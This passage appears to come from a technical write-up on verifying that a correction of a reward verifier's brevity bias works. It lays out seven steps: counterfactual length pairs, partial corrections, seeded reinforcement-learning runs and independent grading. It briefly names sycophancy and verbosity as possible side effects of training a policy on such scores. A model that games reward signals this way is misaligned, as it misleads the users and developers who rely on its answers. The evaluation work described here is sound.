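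The survey is most useful for identifying which measurements are missing, and it does not show that the 30 methods fail. These measurements are easier to make for verifiers than for chat reward models, because the true reward is mostly correctness, which an exact check can often determine.

### A procedure for checking a correction

A developer who wants to claim that a verifier's brevity bias is gone could proceed as follows.

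1. Measure the bias before correcting it, using counterfactual pairs made by both lengthening and shortening answers. Keep the sign of the result, and decide in advance how large a remaining effect is acceptable, for instance a tenth of the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

2. Estimate the correction within questions, and test it on questions that played no part in the estimate. A pooled correlation near zero is not enough, as the AlpacaEval and GSM8K results show. Repeat the estimate on data with a different source of labels, and see whether the outcome changes.

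3. Try partial corrections. With the local-average method, this means using $r - c\,\hat b(\ell)$ for values of $c$ between 0 and 1. If half the correction improves the trained policy and the full correction harms it, the full correction was too large. If no value of $c$ helps, length probably carried real information about correctness, and the verifier needs a better way to judge content.

4. Compare accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. The two should move closer together without a fall in the total. If the second is now clearly lower, the scorer has acquired a verbosity bias.

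5. Compare the spread of scores before and after, on the same outputs. If it has changed, rescale the corrected scores before training, so that a weaker or stronger reward signal does not pass for an effect of the correction.

6. Select outputs with the original and the corrected verifier, using best-of-N on at least two generators from different developers. Then run short reinforcement learning with both verifiers under the same settings and with several seeds. Four seeds left an interval 23 points wide for TriviaQA accuracy. If differences between seeds caused most of that uncertainty, halving it would take about 16.

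7. Grade the resulting outputs with a check that had no part in training the verifier. Record length, hedging, stated confidence and formatting alongside correctness, and add sycophancy if the policy will talk to users. Include tasks with open answers, since multiple-choice accuracy did not register the damage in the length-penalty experiment.

If correctness does not fall and the other features stay within the preset margins, the developer can report that the correction worked for the generators and features tested. The developer needs to repeat steps 6 and 7 for each new generator.
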